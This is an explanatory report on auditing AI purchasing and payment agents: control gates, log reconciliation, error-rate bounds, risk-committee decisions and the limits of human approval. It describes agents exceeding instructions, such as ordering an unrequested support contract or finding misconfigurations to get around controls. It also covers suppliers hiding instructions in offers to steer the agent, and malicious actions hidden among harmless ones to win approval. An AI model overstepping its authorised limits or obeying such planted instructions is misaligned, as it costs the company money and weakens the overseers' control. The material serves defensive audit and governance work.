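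An agent may get past a control by a route that nobody listed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices on incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies note that it may also apply to companies that deploy them. The agencies say developers should build controls "with the expectation that SI agents will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" (quoted in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*).

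According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also suggest placing canaries, decoys that reveal when an agent has gained access it shouldn't have. For example, a company could leave an unused ordering password where the purchasing agent might find it and raise an alarm if anyone logs in with it.

#### Matching the gate's log with the orders

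Testing each route shows where an order could bypass the gate. Reconciliation, or matching two sets of records entry by entry, shows whether any did. The auditor takes all the agent's orders for a month from the ordering system and looks for the gate's decision on each one.

Suppose the ordering system has 8,000 orders from the agent, but the gate's log contains decisions for only 7,985 of them. The other 15 bypassed the gate. An investigation might trace them to a small program that resends orders directly to the ordering system when a connection drops. Even if all 15 were for printer paper, a EUR 50,000 order resent by the same program would also bypass the gate.

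The auditor also compares the amounts. If the gate allowed an order for EUR 4,800 and the ordering system recorded it at EUR 9,600, a person or a system doubled the quantity after the check, and Goujon's condition that the two actions be identical is not met. If the gate allowed an order that the ordering system never received, the cause is usually a dropped connection, but the purchase could also have gone somewhere else.

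In the March outage, this comparison would have shown about 4,400 orders without a matching decision, all from the same eleven working days. A company that ran it nightly would have found the problem by 4 March.

The comparison depends on the records being independent of each other. If engineers built the check into the ordering system, one administrator may be able to alter both the log and the orders. The auditor can then use an outside record, such as vendors' invoices or the bank's list of payments. Those would also show purchases that the agent made on a supplier's website with the company's card, which neither the check nor the ordering system would have recorded.

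#### Agents that nobody listed

All of this assumes that the company knows which agents it has, which internal auditors have reason to doubt. In *The Biggest AI Audit Risk Is What You Can't See* (2026), by the research and advisory company Gartner, 83% of audit leaders called AI governance a priority for the year, but only 34% were confident they could address it. Gartner recommends that internal auditors check whether the company's inventory of AI systems is complete and reliable, and build their own view where it falls short.

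An auditor can look for unknown agents by starting from the systems that agents act on. The auditor can list every software account that placed an order, changed a customer record or sent a payment last month, then remove those that belong to known programs and agents. Any account left on the list needs an owner.

### When the control is the model's behaviour

Gates cannot enforce rules that software cannot check. Suppose the purchasing agent must order only what the employee asked for. An employee asks for a keyboard, and the agent orders the keyboard and a two-year support contract. The gate allows the order because the vendor is on the list and the amount is small. Only the model's own handling of the request can prevent this kind of error, so the company has to estimate how often the model gets it wrong.

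The platform team runs 300 test requests, an experienced buyer compares each resulting order with the request, and every order matches. The team has not shown that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual practice is to find the value of p for which that chance is 5%, and to call it the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1%

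An error rate of 1% or more would produce at least one error in 300 trials more than 95% of the time, so 300 trials without an error suggest that the rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. At 400 orders a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean an average of almost four wrong orders a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to show it.

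The team needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to bound the rate at one in 1,000. That rate still allows two wrong orders in a five-day week. If a buyer takes two minutes to judge each trial, 3,000 trials take 100 hours and 300 take ten. If one of the 3,000 trials fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the team would need roughly 4,700 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to one in 1,000.

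A small test can also miss a real problem. If the agent gets one order in 1,000 wrong, 300 trials will show no errors about 74% of the time, and the company will then see a wrong order every two or three working days.

Moving a rule from the model's instructions into a gate therefore makes it easier to audit as well as harder to break. A few well-chosen test cases can support the claim that the gate enforces the EUR 5,000 limit. If the limit were in the instructions, testing it would take thousands of trials and still leave some doubt.

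#### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose the team wrote 30 requests and ran each one ten times. If the model handles a given request nearly the same way every time, the team effectively has 30 trials instead of 300, and the bound is about 9.5%, or 38 wrong orders a day.

The trials must also resemble the live work. Engineers tend to write clear requests, while employees write vague ones such as "same as last time but the bigger one". Reviewing a random sample of real orders avoids this problem, but it finds errors only after the agent has placed the orders. If a buyer reviews 300 of a month's 8,000 orders and finds no mismatch, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 80 of that month's orders were wrong.

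The result depends on whether the person judging the trials notices the errors. If a buyer misses half of them, the upper bound on the error rate after 300 apparently clean trials is about 2%, or eight orders a day. The team can measure how many errors the buyer catches by mixing a few deliberately wrong orders into the trials.

Finally, the rate must stay the same, but a new model or a new kind of request can change it. This assumption is weakest when someone is trying to cause an error, because an attacker does not send a random sample of requests. A supplier who wants to sell support contracts can hide instructions to the agent in its offers and vary the wording. If one wording in 100 works, a supplier who tries 300 has about a 95% chance of finding one that does, by the same arithmetic as the bound. The supplier can then use that wording in every offer.

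A low error rate on ordinary requests does not show how an agent will handle hostile ones. A company can have people attack the agent on purpose. Successful attacks reveal weaknesses, but there is no sound way to estimate from failed attacks how often others would succeed. Where a hostile supplier could cause a serious loss, the company needs a limit that holds whatever the model does.

### When evidence expires

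When somebody changes a system that the company has tested, only some of the evidence still applies. The table shows which evidence still applies after changes to the purchasing agent.

| Change | What the company should test again | What can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Trials of the model's behaviour; the search for unlisted routes | Live attempts against the gate |
| Edited instructions | Trials of the model's behaviour | Live attempts and the list of routes |
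| New tool | The list of routes; trials of tasks that could use the tool | Live attempts on the old routes |
| Wider permission | The list of routes; live attempts with the agent's account | Tests of the gate's own logic |
| New gate software or a new limit | Live attempts; the exported configuration | Trials of the model's behaviour |

A new model affects the search for routes because a more capable one may find a gap that the old one never used. The old test account with the working password could cause no harm for a year until a new model tries it. The gate's logic doesn't depend on which model proposes the order, but a new model might write orders in a form the gate may never have processed, such as a combined purchase and return.

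Auditors already have a method for deciding how much testing to repeat. If they test a control in September and report on it as of 31 December, the PCAOB has them consider how strong the earlier evidence was, how long the remaining period is, and whether anything significant has changed. For the gate, a clean record of changes from September to December might be nearly enough.

Changes that the company cannot see are harder to deal with, and a vendor may update a rented model without notice. The company can ask for a fixed version and repeat a standard set of trials every month. If the error rate rose from one in 1,000 to one in 50, a set of 300 trials would almost certainly produce at least one failure. A single failure doesn't prove that the model changed, because at the old rate about one month in four would have a failure anyway. A small rise in the error rate would probably go unnoticed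 for some months.

Some evidence goes out of date even if nothing changes. The PCAOB expects auditors to establish a new baseline for an automated control after a period that depends on the circumstances, including how serious an error would be. New evidence is also needed after an interruption. The Vanguard USA reports that NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work before restarting agents after an incident. For example, if the purchasing agent placed 40 identical orders and staff cut off its access, they should retest the duplicate check and the shutdown before restoring access.

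### Published guidance on testing agents

The US government has not finished writing a ready-made procedure for auditing agents. NIST is preparing control overlays, which adapt selected controls from its SP 800-53 catalogue to particular kinds of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes one overlay for single agents and another for systems of several agents.

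In May 2026, Pillitteri expected a draft on agents between late summer and early autumn and final guidance by 2027, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). The slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) showed a planned volume on controls for agentic systems. But when NIST updated the project page with the project's new name on 20 October, the only overlay material it offered was an outline for predictive AI, such as sales forecasting. NIST also hasn't settled what AI systems should log. It plans to study logging and forensic evidence for AI, which could lead it to update its general guidance on managing logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

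*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), released in June by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives auditors steps for checking companies that use AI services. The control on security boundaries for agents has five steps. The auditor verifies that the company's acceptable-use policy covers agents, that employees receive training, that the company has a documented process for approving agent tools, that it monitors how staff use them, and that vendors must document what their agents can do and which controls they have.

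The auditor does not try to push an agent past its boundary in any of the five steps. The company whose check covered only the web page could satisfy all of them while its agent's orders went through unchecked. The steps would mainly produce evidence that the company has documented how it governs agents, plus some evidence from monitoring.

Other parts of the guidelines are more demanding, though the auditor still mostly confirms that someone else ran the tests. Auditors should verify that the company regularly runs security tests with adversarial scenarios and has people attack its controls over the model's inputs and outputs, including in cases where an AI system has more power to act than its task requires. The Alliance also wants independent assessments at least once a year that do not rely solely on the provider's audits, and interviews about how the company maintains assurance after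 a model update.

That is understandable in guidelines for customers, many of whom use agents inside a vendor's software and cannot test it by sending a forbidden order. The company with the purchasing agent runs its own gate and ordering system, so its auditor can run this test. For that company, the five steps on boundaries need at least two additions: sending a forbidden order over each route the agent can reach, and comparing the gate's log with the orders the company actually placed.

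## How does a risk committee reach its decision?

Members of a risk committee receive a proposal before the meeting, discuss it for perhaps half an hour, and decide whether an agent may go live. They do not send forbidden orders or match logs themselves, so their decision can only be as good as the information in the proposal and their questions about it.

Suppose the finance director wants the purchasing agent to pay vendors' invoices as well as place orders. Three clerks now pay about 300 invoices a day, worth EUR 200 each on average. The proposal goes to the risk committee because the agent would gain authority over the company's cash.

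### What the committee should receive

The proposal should open with a purpose and limits that someone can test. Here, the agent pays an invoice only if the amount matches an order and a delivery note, and only into the bank account on the vendor's record. It pays at most EUR 5,000 per invoice and EUR 150,000 a day. A normal day's invoices come to about EUR 60,000, so the daily limit leaves room for busy days. Members can also see from the daily limit how much the agent could wrongly pay out in a day if every other control failed.

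In Business Standard's *AI errors could pose cascading risks to financial institutions*, C S Setty, chairman of State Bank of India, gives a longer list of what an institution must understand about an autonomous system: what it may do, what information it may access, which decisions it may take and when a person must intervene. The finance director therefore needs to add that the agent reads invoices, orders and delivery notes, and that a clerk decides what happens to any invoice the payment system holds.

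The proposal also includes the risk tier, here Tier 1 on the OCC's scale, which the risk function should confirm. A map of controls then pairs each possible harm with the control meant to stop it.

| What could go wrong | Control | Where it runs | Latest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a false invoice | Match with the order and delivery note | Payment system | 40 false invoices on 12 October, 2 paid; all 40 held on 19 October after a repair |
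| Money goes to a fraudster's account | Payment only to the account on the vendor's record | Payment system | 10 attempts on 12 October, all refused |
| The agent pays an invoice twice | Nightly comparison of payments | Separate program | None |
| The agent pays in full for damaged goods | Instruction to read comments on the delivery note | The model's instructions | 300 trials, 4 wrong payments |

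The map shows members that nobody has tested the nightly comparison, and that only an instruction protects the company from paying for damaged goods. A policy could hide these weaknesses by describing all four controls with equal confidence.

The proposal should also list known gaps. In this example, one employee can change a vendor's bank details without a second person's approval. The payment system would then send money to the new account, as designed.

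Finally, the proposal names an owner, here the finance director, and explains how to stop the agent. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists procedures to suspend an AI system and reverse harmful actions among the things a bank should consider. The committee needs to know who can withdraw the payment agent's permission, how long that took in the last drill, and who would then pay the invoices. If the company has moved all three clerks to other jobs, members may hesitate to stop the agent even when they should.

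In a September 2026 survey of 1,500 technology leaders, 98% of organisations had withdrawn an AI deployment because of errors or unexpected behaviour, according to ITWeb's *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink*. The data company Cloudera commissioned the survey, and the figure looks high, but a committee should still assume that it may need the stop procedure.

### Questions that reveal an enforced control

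Members can learn a lot about a control by asking how it has worked in practice. The table lists five questions, each with two answers, one describing a control that is only documented and the other a control that is enforced.

| Question | Documented only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Who last tried to break it, and what happened? | "The policy forbids that, and nobody has reported a problem." | "A tester sent 40 false invoices. The system paid two, and we fixed the fault." |
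| What refuses the payment? | "The agent knows the rules." | "The payment system refuses it, whatever the agent sends." |
| How else could the agent pay someone? | "It has no reason to." | "It could reach a company card, so we removed its access." |
| Who can change the limit? | "Only authorised staff." | "Four engineers can, with a second approval. The last change was on 3 September." |
| What happens if the check breaks down? | "It's very reliable." | "Payments stop. That happened for 40 minutes in August." |

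The enforced answers contain dates, numbers and failures, which members can check against records. If nobody has ever got past a control, members should ask how hard testers tried. The two false invoices that the system paid were in US dollars, so a tester who sent only euro invoices would have reported no failures.

### What the committee can decide

The committee can approve the proposal as it stands, but that would be hard to justify for the payment agent because nobody has tested the check for duplicate payments.

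The committee can approve a smaller version of the proposal, limited in time or scope. For example, it could let the agent pay invoices until 28 February, but only up to EUR 500 and only from vendors the company has paid for at least a year. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, by Freas, Werry and Simon, summarises a case from the FSB's June draft that shows another way to limit scope. A bank's agentic system looks for new fraud patterns and proposes detection rules, but people review each rule before it takes effect. The system now drives 75% of the bank's card fraud rules.

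Limited approval works only if it ends as planned. The platform team can set the agent's payment permission to expire on 28 February, so that the clerks resume the work unless the committee renews the permission. Members should also agree in advance what evidence would justify renewal. Three months of payments would provide plenty of evidence about ordinary errors but very little about fraud, since nobody may attempt it in that time.

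The committee can require a compensating control, which covers a gap that the company can't close immediately. For example, until the company requires a second person to approve changes to vendor records, a clerk could phone the vendor before the agent pays into a changed bank account. The clerk should use the number already on file, because a fraudster would put a new one on the invoice.

The committee can also accept the residual risk. The agent paid in full for damaged or missing goods in 4 of 300 trials. If about six invoices a day involve such goods, it would make about 20 wrong payments a year, worth EUR 4,000 at the average amount. With so few trials, the true rate could be more than twice as high, which would cost about EUR 9,000 a year. The committee decides whether that fits the company's risk appetite, and the finance director signs for it. Members should also ask how often the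 clerks make the same mistake.

The committee can also refuse approval. Freas and colleagues describe a large bank that built a machine-learning model for trading and expected it to beat the bank's existing one. In testing, it did not do so consistently, its training data did not represent live data, and its complexity made it harder to evaluate. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one. A refusal is most useful when the committee explains what evidence would change its decision, and these test results show what that evidence would be.

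A sensible committee would combine several of these for the payment agent. It could approve the smaller version until 28 February, require the telephone calls, accept the losses on damaged goods, and forbid any payment until someone has tested the duplicate check.

### Tracking conditions and reopening a decision

Each condition needs an owner, a due date and the evidence required to close it. Someone other than the owner should check that evidence. The minutes should also record what happens if the deadline is missed. For the duplicate check, the platform team can withhold the payment permission until the risk function confirms the test. A missed deadline then delays the launch, and nobody has to remember to chase it.

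The FCA found that some firms had no formal steps to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. By contrast, several large banks in the FSB's draft keep a central inventory that records the purpose, scope, risk rating and responsible person for each use of AI. The software tracks approvals and open issues automatically. The inventory also helps the banks find models that depend on one another, which matters when a fault in one affects several agents.

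A material change to an agent's authority calls for a new decision, and smaller changes also need watching. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB's final report warned that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. An edited prompt may need only new tests, but the committee should review the proposal again if the results get worse.

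Other events should also reopen the decision:

- a serious incident, or a near miss that revealed an unknown gap
- a condition that the owner failed to meet
- the departure of the named owner
- a material change by the model's supplier
- the end of a limited approval

The FCA has said agents need "continuous, conditional assurance", according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The regulator also expects firms' incident reporting to include significant AI failures and near misses. If a clerk stops an agent from paying a fraudster, the company loses no money, but the committee learns that the earlier controls failed.

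### Figures a committee can read regularly

Most members won't read logs, but they can follow a few indicators from month to month.

**Refusals** are payments that the system held or rejected. If it held nine a day in the first month and none in the third, members should ask whether payments still pass through the check. A sudden rise could come from a badly written rule or an attempted fraud. The committee should see refusals beside the total number of payments, because nine a day is half the rate if the number of payments has doubled.

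**Overrides** are cases where a person released a held payment or switched off a control. Members should ask who did it and why. If clerks release almost every payment the system holds, the rule may be too strict, or the clerks may no longer be looking closely.

The committee needs to know how late each overdue test is, as well as how many there are. A test of the payment limit that is nine months late is more worrying than five tests of internal drafting tools that are a week late.

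The number of **agents without an owner** should be zero. It tends to rise when managers leave or departments merge, and the count is reliable only if the company's inventory of agents is complete.

A large company with many agents and no reported incidents should check whether anybody is recording them. IBM's June survey of technology executives found that organisations had an average of 54 agent incidents in the past year that needed human correction, and that 17% of these, or about nine per organisation, took more than four hours to contain. These are the executives' own figures.

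Counts of activity are less useful than measures of outcomes. In *Rebuilding AI Governance to Oversee Agents*, Bernhardt (2026) argues that boards should oversee what agents change in the organisation instead of how many tasks they complete. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) interviewed executives for *Reimagine 2026* and found one organisation that looked 88% "adopted", although fewer than one in 5,000 sessions produced better work, according to Help Net Security's *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*. For the payment agent, the number of invoices paid is an activity count, while the amount of money paid wrongly and how much of it the company recovered are outcomes.

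### One bank's published procedure

Few companies publish how their committees review AI. Commonwealth Bank of Australia does in *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), which describes the procedure but not individual decisions. The bank treats AI as a material risk, so its board sets a risk appetite for it every year. Its AI Risk Committee sits below the executive team and above the business units, according to iTnews' *CBA sets up dedicated AI risk committee for governance*.

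At the idea stage, the bank pre-screens systems to identify those that may need more oversight. Experts and senior leaders review those systems before development begins. The bank also makes a preliminary assessment of the model's risk, which determines how much governance the model needs.

Before launch, the developers test the model, and an employee independent of them reviews it. The depth of this review depends on the model's risk rating. An authorised individual must then approve the model, and a technical committee may also take part if the rating requires it. Safety measures may include a way to shut the model down or switch to a fall-back. After launch, the bank monitors the model, and some updates need another independent review and approval.

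The AI Risk Committee oversees the framework for AI risk and offers "challenge and advice" on higher-risk uses. A separate Model Risk Governance Committee supports the approval of models. The bank requires an authorised individual to approve each model, which makes it harder for committee members to blame one another. However, the approver may ignore the objections of a committee that only advises. To reduce this risk, a company could require the approver to explain in writing any decision to go against the committee's advice.

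Commonwealth Bank may also be the bank in the FSB's fraud example. It reports screening about 80 million events a day and cutting fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of its 2026 financial year, and the FSB's figures are almost identical. If it is the same bank, its system lets an agent propose changes but leaves the final decision to people.

### Speed against scrutiny

AWS argues in *Reimagine 2026* that slow reviews can reduce control. Over nine months it held confidential interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries. Some organisations still used review processes designed for six-month IT programmes on work that takes days. When a two-week experiment had to wait a month for approval, some teams stopped asking, and the report describes policy as pushing such work "underground". A committee that delays every request, even if it refuses none, may therefore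 know less about its company's agents than one that decides quickly.

AWS would sell more cloud and AI services if companies approved them faster. Interviews can also show that teams go around a process, but not how many do. Still, the teams' incentive is easy to understand, and AWS continues to recommend controls, advising companies to build governance into their systems and set security limits outside the agent.

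In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables, one with challenger banks and larger UK-focused banks, one with global systemically important banks, and one with insurers. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), second-line risk functions remained cautious about AI, which could delay its deployment. Participants disagreed about whether this caution was excessive. Possible causes were a shortage of AI skills and a wish to prove full compliance with supervisors' expectations.

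Several participants doubted that traditional validation could continue in its current form as generative AI and agents spread. Validators have tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, which becomes less feasible as models grow more complex. These participants wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring the outcomes of whole systems, and on guardrails around those outcomes. For the payment agent, this would mean spending less time on why the model misread a delivery note and more on whether the payment system withholds payment on a false invoice.

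A faster committee would not remove every delay. Participants also mentioned slow contract negotiations with AI suppliers and the data protection assessments that the law sometimes requires. A company should find out where proposals are held up before it weakens the committee's review.

Surveys leave it unclear how serious the conflict is. In IBM's study, 77% of technology executives said AI adoption was already outpacing their governance. In Cloudera's survey, only 28% of respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa said AI was advancing faster than their controls could handle, although 75% named governance as a barrier. The questions and samples differ, and both companies sell products meant to address the problem they describe. Cloudera's survey also found that 49% of respondents worldwide would strengthen governance from the beginning if they could start again.

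The FCA found firms that were adding governance after deployment. When risks emerged, these firms had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions, which is the strongest reason not to simply speed up approval. A company that approves the payment agent in a day and decides later who is accountable for it could end up in the same position.

#### Sorting proposals before the queue

Much of the conflict goes away if the committee doesn't see every proposal. If the committee meets monthly, a proposal waits about two weeks on average before anyone discusses it, and another month if members send it back. An experiment that uses copies of old invoices and can't reach the payment system doesn't need to wait for a meeting, provided the data carries no other risk, because the committee's approval matters when the agent gains authority to act on live systems.

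The Brazilian bank Bradesco uses a classification tree to sort its AI projects, Help Net Security reports. Rafael Cavalcanti, the bank's chief data officer, built the tree around three questions about each use: whether it involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay in the loop. Each combination of answers determines a risk level and a set of controls. If each question has two answers, there are eight combinations, so a team can find out the requirements in minutes.

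These three questions would not be enough for the purchasing agent, because ordering paper and paying invoices could get the same answers. A company whose agents handle money should also consider the OCC's factors of financial impact and reversibility. In its final text, the FSB asks firms to scale human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

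#### Widening an agent's authority step by step

AWS also recommends starting with human approval, giving an agent more autonomy only after it proves reliable, and keeping the option to withdraw that autonomy. For the payment agent, a clerk might approve every payment in the first month and only those above EUR 500 in the next two months. The committee could then use the company's own results to decide whether to allow the full EUR 5,000 limit.

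The comparison with a new hire is useful for ordering the steps but misleading about the evidence. When the FSB dropped its "synthetic employees" advice, it warned that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. An employee who does well for three months will probably perform similarly in the fourth, but an agent's record may stop being a good guide when its supplier replaces the model. A clean probation is also weak evidence that an agent can resist fraud if nobody attempted fraud during it. The committee should therefore link each step to a number of checked payments and a set of attempted attacks, and repeat the relevant tests after the model changes.

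### Committees without technical members

A committee of lawyers, accountants and former executives can judge much of the proposal, including whether EUR 150,000 a day is too much to put at risk, whether the finance director is the right owner, and whether the company could manage without the agent for a week. It can also notice that a box in the map of controls is marked "none". It is much less able to judge whether 40 false invoices were a demanding test, or whether the list of routes to the payment system is complete.

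Training helps with some of this. Setty wants bank directors to be able to assess model risks, data governance, cybersecurity and bias, and says they need to understand AI's risks more than the methods for building it. Setty suggests adding lessons on AI to the annual cybersecurity drill expected of Indian bank boards. In a useful drill for the payment agent, committee members would watch the platform team withdraw the agent's permission, time the process, and then ask the clerks to take over.

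The committee can bring in independent testers for questions its members can't judge. The testers should choose their own attacks and report the results to the committee, including any that the platform team disputes. The committee should also set the testers' task, because a tester who is only allowed to send invoices in euros could miss the same fault.

A technical sub-committee can examine the proposal before the main meeting and ask questions that the full committee would not think of. But the main committee may then start to approve whatever the specialists recommend. The specialists should explain the remaining risk in terms of money and harm, and record disagreements, so that the main committee still has a decision to make.

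Internal audit can report directly to the committee rather than through the managers who want the agent approved, so members can check the finance director's account against an independent one. But internal auditors may also lack technical knowledge.

All of these remedies need people who understand AI, and participants at the Bank of England's roundtables gave the shortage of such people as one reason for slow approvals. A company with one qualified tester should assign that person to agents that can move money or affect customers, and use simpler checks for the rest. A company with no qualified tester can hire one from outside for its riskiest proposals, or continue to have a clerk approve every payment until it can hire one.

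## When does human approval count as a control?

A clerk's approval of payments counts as a control only if the clerk would refuse a bad one. Risk committees often hear that "a person approves it" and can easily accept this without the test results they would want from a payment system. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents in pharmaceutical trials, treats human review like any other control, whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation.

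### Approving first, or watching with the power to stop

According to National Law Review, the OCC's framework distinguishes two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an action before the agent carries it out. With a human on the loop, the agent works independently while a person actively monitors it and can intervene in practice. The right amount of human involvement depends on some of the same factors as the risk tier, such as whether anyone can reverse the result.

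The manager who approves a EUR 6,000 order is in the loop. For the 370 smaller orders, the company could ask a buyer to watch them go out. Over an eight-hour day the agent places an order every 72 seconds, and if each one reaches the vendor immediately, the buyer can only try to cancel it afterward. Holding every order for 30 minutes before sending it would give the buyer a chance to stop it. Without that delay, watching is a detective control.

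*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The head of purchasing does this when reading a monthly report. This review can lead to better limits, but it won't stop an individual order.

### What a reviewer needs

Under the OCC's framework, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, modify or halt what the system does. Just clicking a button to approve something may not count as meaningful oversight. For the purchasing agent, the manager would have to know roughly what a laptop costs, see the employee's request and any other orders that came from the same request, be able to refuse a director, and have enough time to review each order.

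Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets similar conditions for high-risk systems, which providers must design so that people can oversee them effectively. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) summarises the requirement as oversight by people who can genuinely interpret, intervene and override. The Act also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

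Neither document specifies how long a review should take or how many bad actions a reviewer should catch. A company could appear to comply with both by appointing a qualified manager and providing a "refuse" button, even if the manager approved everything.

Many approval screens don't give the reviewer enough information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show one raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 31 cases, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. In purchasing, the equivalent is a message that reads "Approve order 48213, EUR 6,000?" and gives the manager no way to see that the same request produced another order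 an hour ago.

### How people approve in practice

Psychologists studied how people defer to automation long before AI agents. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people doing flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

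Most of the recent usage data comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concerns Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Until this year, Claude Code asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%.

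Many users also turn the prompts off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to monitoring. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, so the interruption rate is weak evidence of whether they would catch something dangerous.

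A reviewer who approved 97% of an agent's commands wasn't necessarily careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless. A company can't tell a careful reviewer from a careless one unless it knows which commands were bad.

#### A test with a planted command

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

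Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it used to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, so a manager spending the company's money might do better. The artificial setting could explain a rate that was low from the start, but it doesn't by itself explain why the rate fell further as the prompts piled up.

#### Independent studies

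*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files, without looking closely. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code (61%) and the rest (67%). So a company can't assume that staff who check an agent's finished work will also check the actions it asks permission for.

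Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and become less careful, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent developers in general. Even so, these results give companies little reason to expect that a training session after a bad approval will help.

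A controlled study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, is closer to purchasing. In it, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of e-mails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the participant had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions. About a third of them approved a $12 travel insurance policy and a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

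Eighteen prompts are too few for fatigue alone to be the explanation. The extra purchases probably looked helpful, and some participants may have decided they wanted them. A manager could easily feel the same about the support contract that the purchasing agent adds to a keyboard order.

### How many orders one person can review

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which deals with reviewing AI output where errors are expensive, states the basic constraint as a formula:

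V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the time the reviewers have. If V × L is greater than C, some items will not get a proper review.

Suppose a careful review of an order takes ten minutes, which is enough to read the request, look for related orders and compare the price with another offer. Reviewing the 30 orders above EUR 5,000 would then take five hours a day. Reviewing all 400 would take about 67 hours a day, which would require more than eight people working full eight-hour days.

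The table shows what happens at other thresholds if the company has one manager with five hours a day. It assumes that 100 orders a day exceed EUR 2,000.

| Approval needed above | Orders to review each day | Time needed at ten minutes each | Time per order in a five-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUR 20,000 | 4 | 40 minutes | 75 minutes |
| EUR 5,000 | 30 | 5 hours | 10 minutes |
| EUR 2,000 | 100 | About 17 hours | 3 minutes |
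| Zero | 400 | About 67 hours | 45 seconds |

Reviewers cannot compare prices in 45 seconds, so a committee that lowers the threshold without adding reviewers also weakens the review of the largest orders, even though the new limit looks stricter in the minutes. There is some evidence from patent offices that reviews get worse when reviewers have less time. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, when promotions cut the hours that examiners had for each application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

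A lower threshold can still stop more bad orders in total. Say one order in 100 is bad, whatever its size. A manager who carefully reviews 30 large orders a day and catches 90% of the bad ones stops about one every four days. A manager who glances at all 400 orders and does as well as Anthropic's testers stops about one every two days, but misses six out of seven of the large bad orders. The choice depends on whether the committee worries more about the number of bad orders or the money at risk.

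Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews (the capacity), then tires, losing two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 50, sending all 125 coding actions to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 72% let 22% through. Turan stresses that these results follow from the assumed fatigue and that nobody has yet fitted the curve to real reviewers. In the same simulation, with a capacity of 25, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones got it approved 40% of the time. A dishonest employee could try the same by hiding a bad request among many routine ones.

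Approvers can also be overloaded for honest reasons. Telukunta and colleagues argue that oversight capacity has to match the agents' peak activity. If 60 large orders arrive on the last day of the financial year, when departments are hurrying to spend their budgets, the manager has five minutes for each.

### How a committee can test its reviewers

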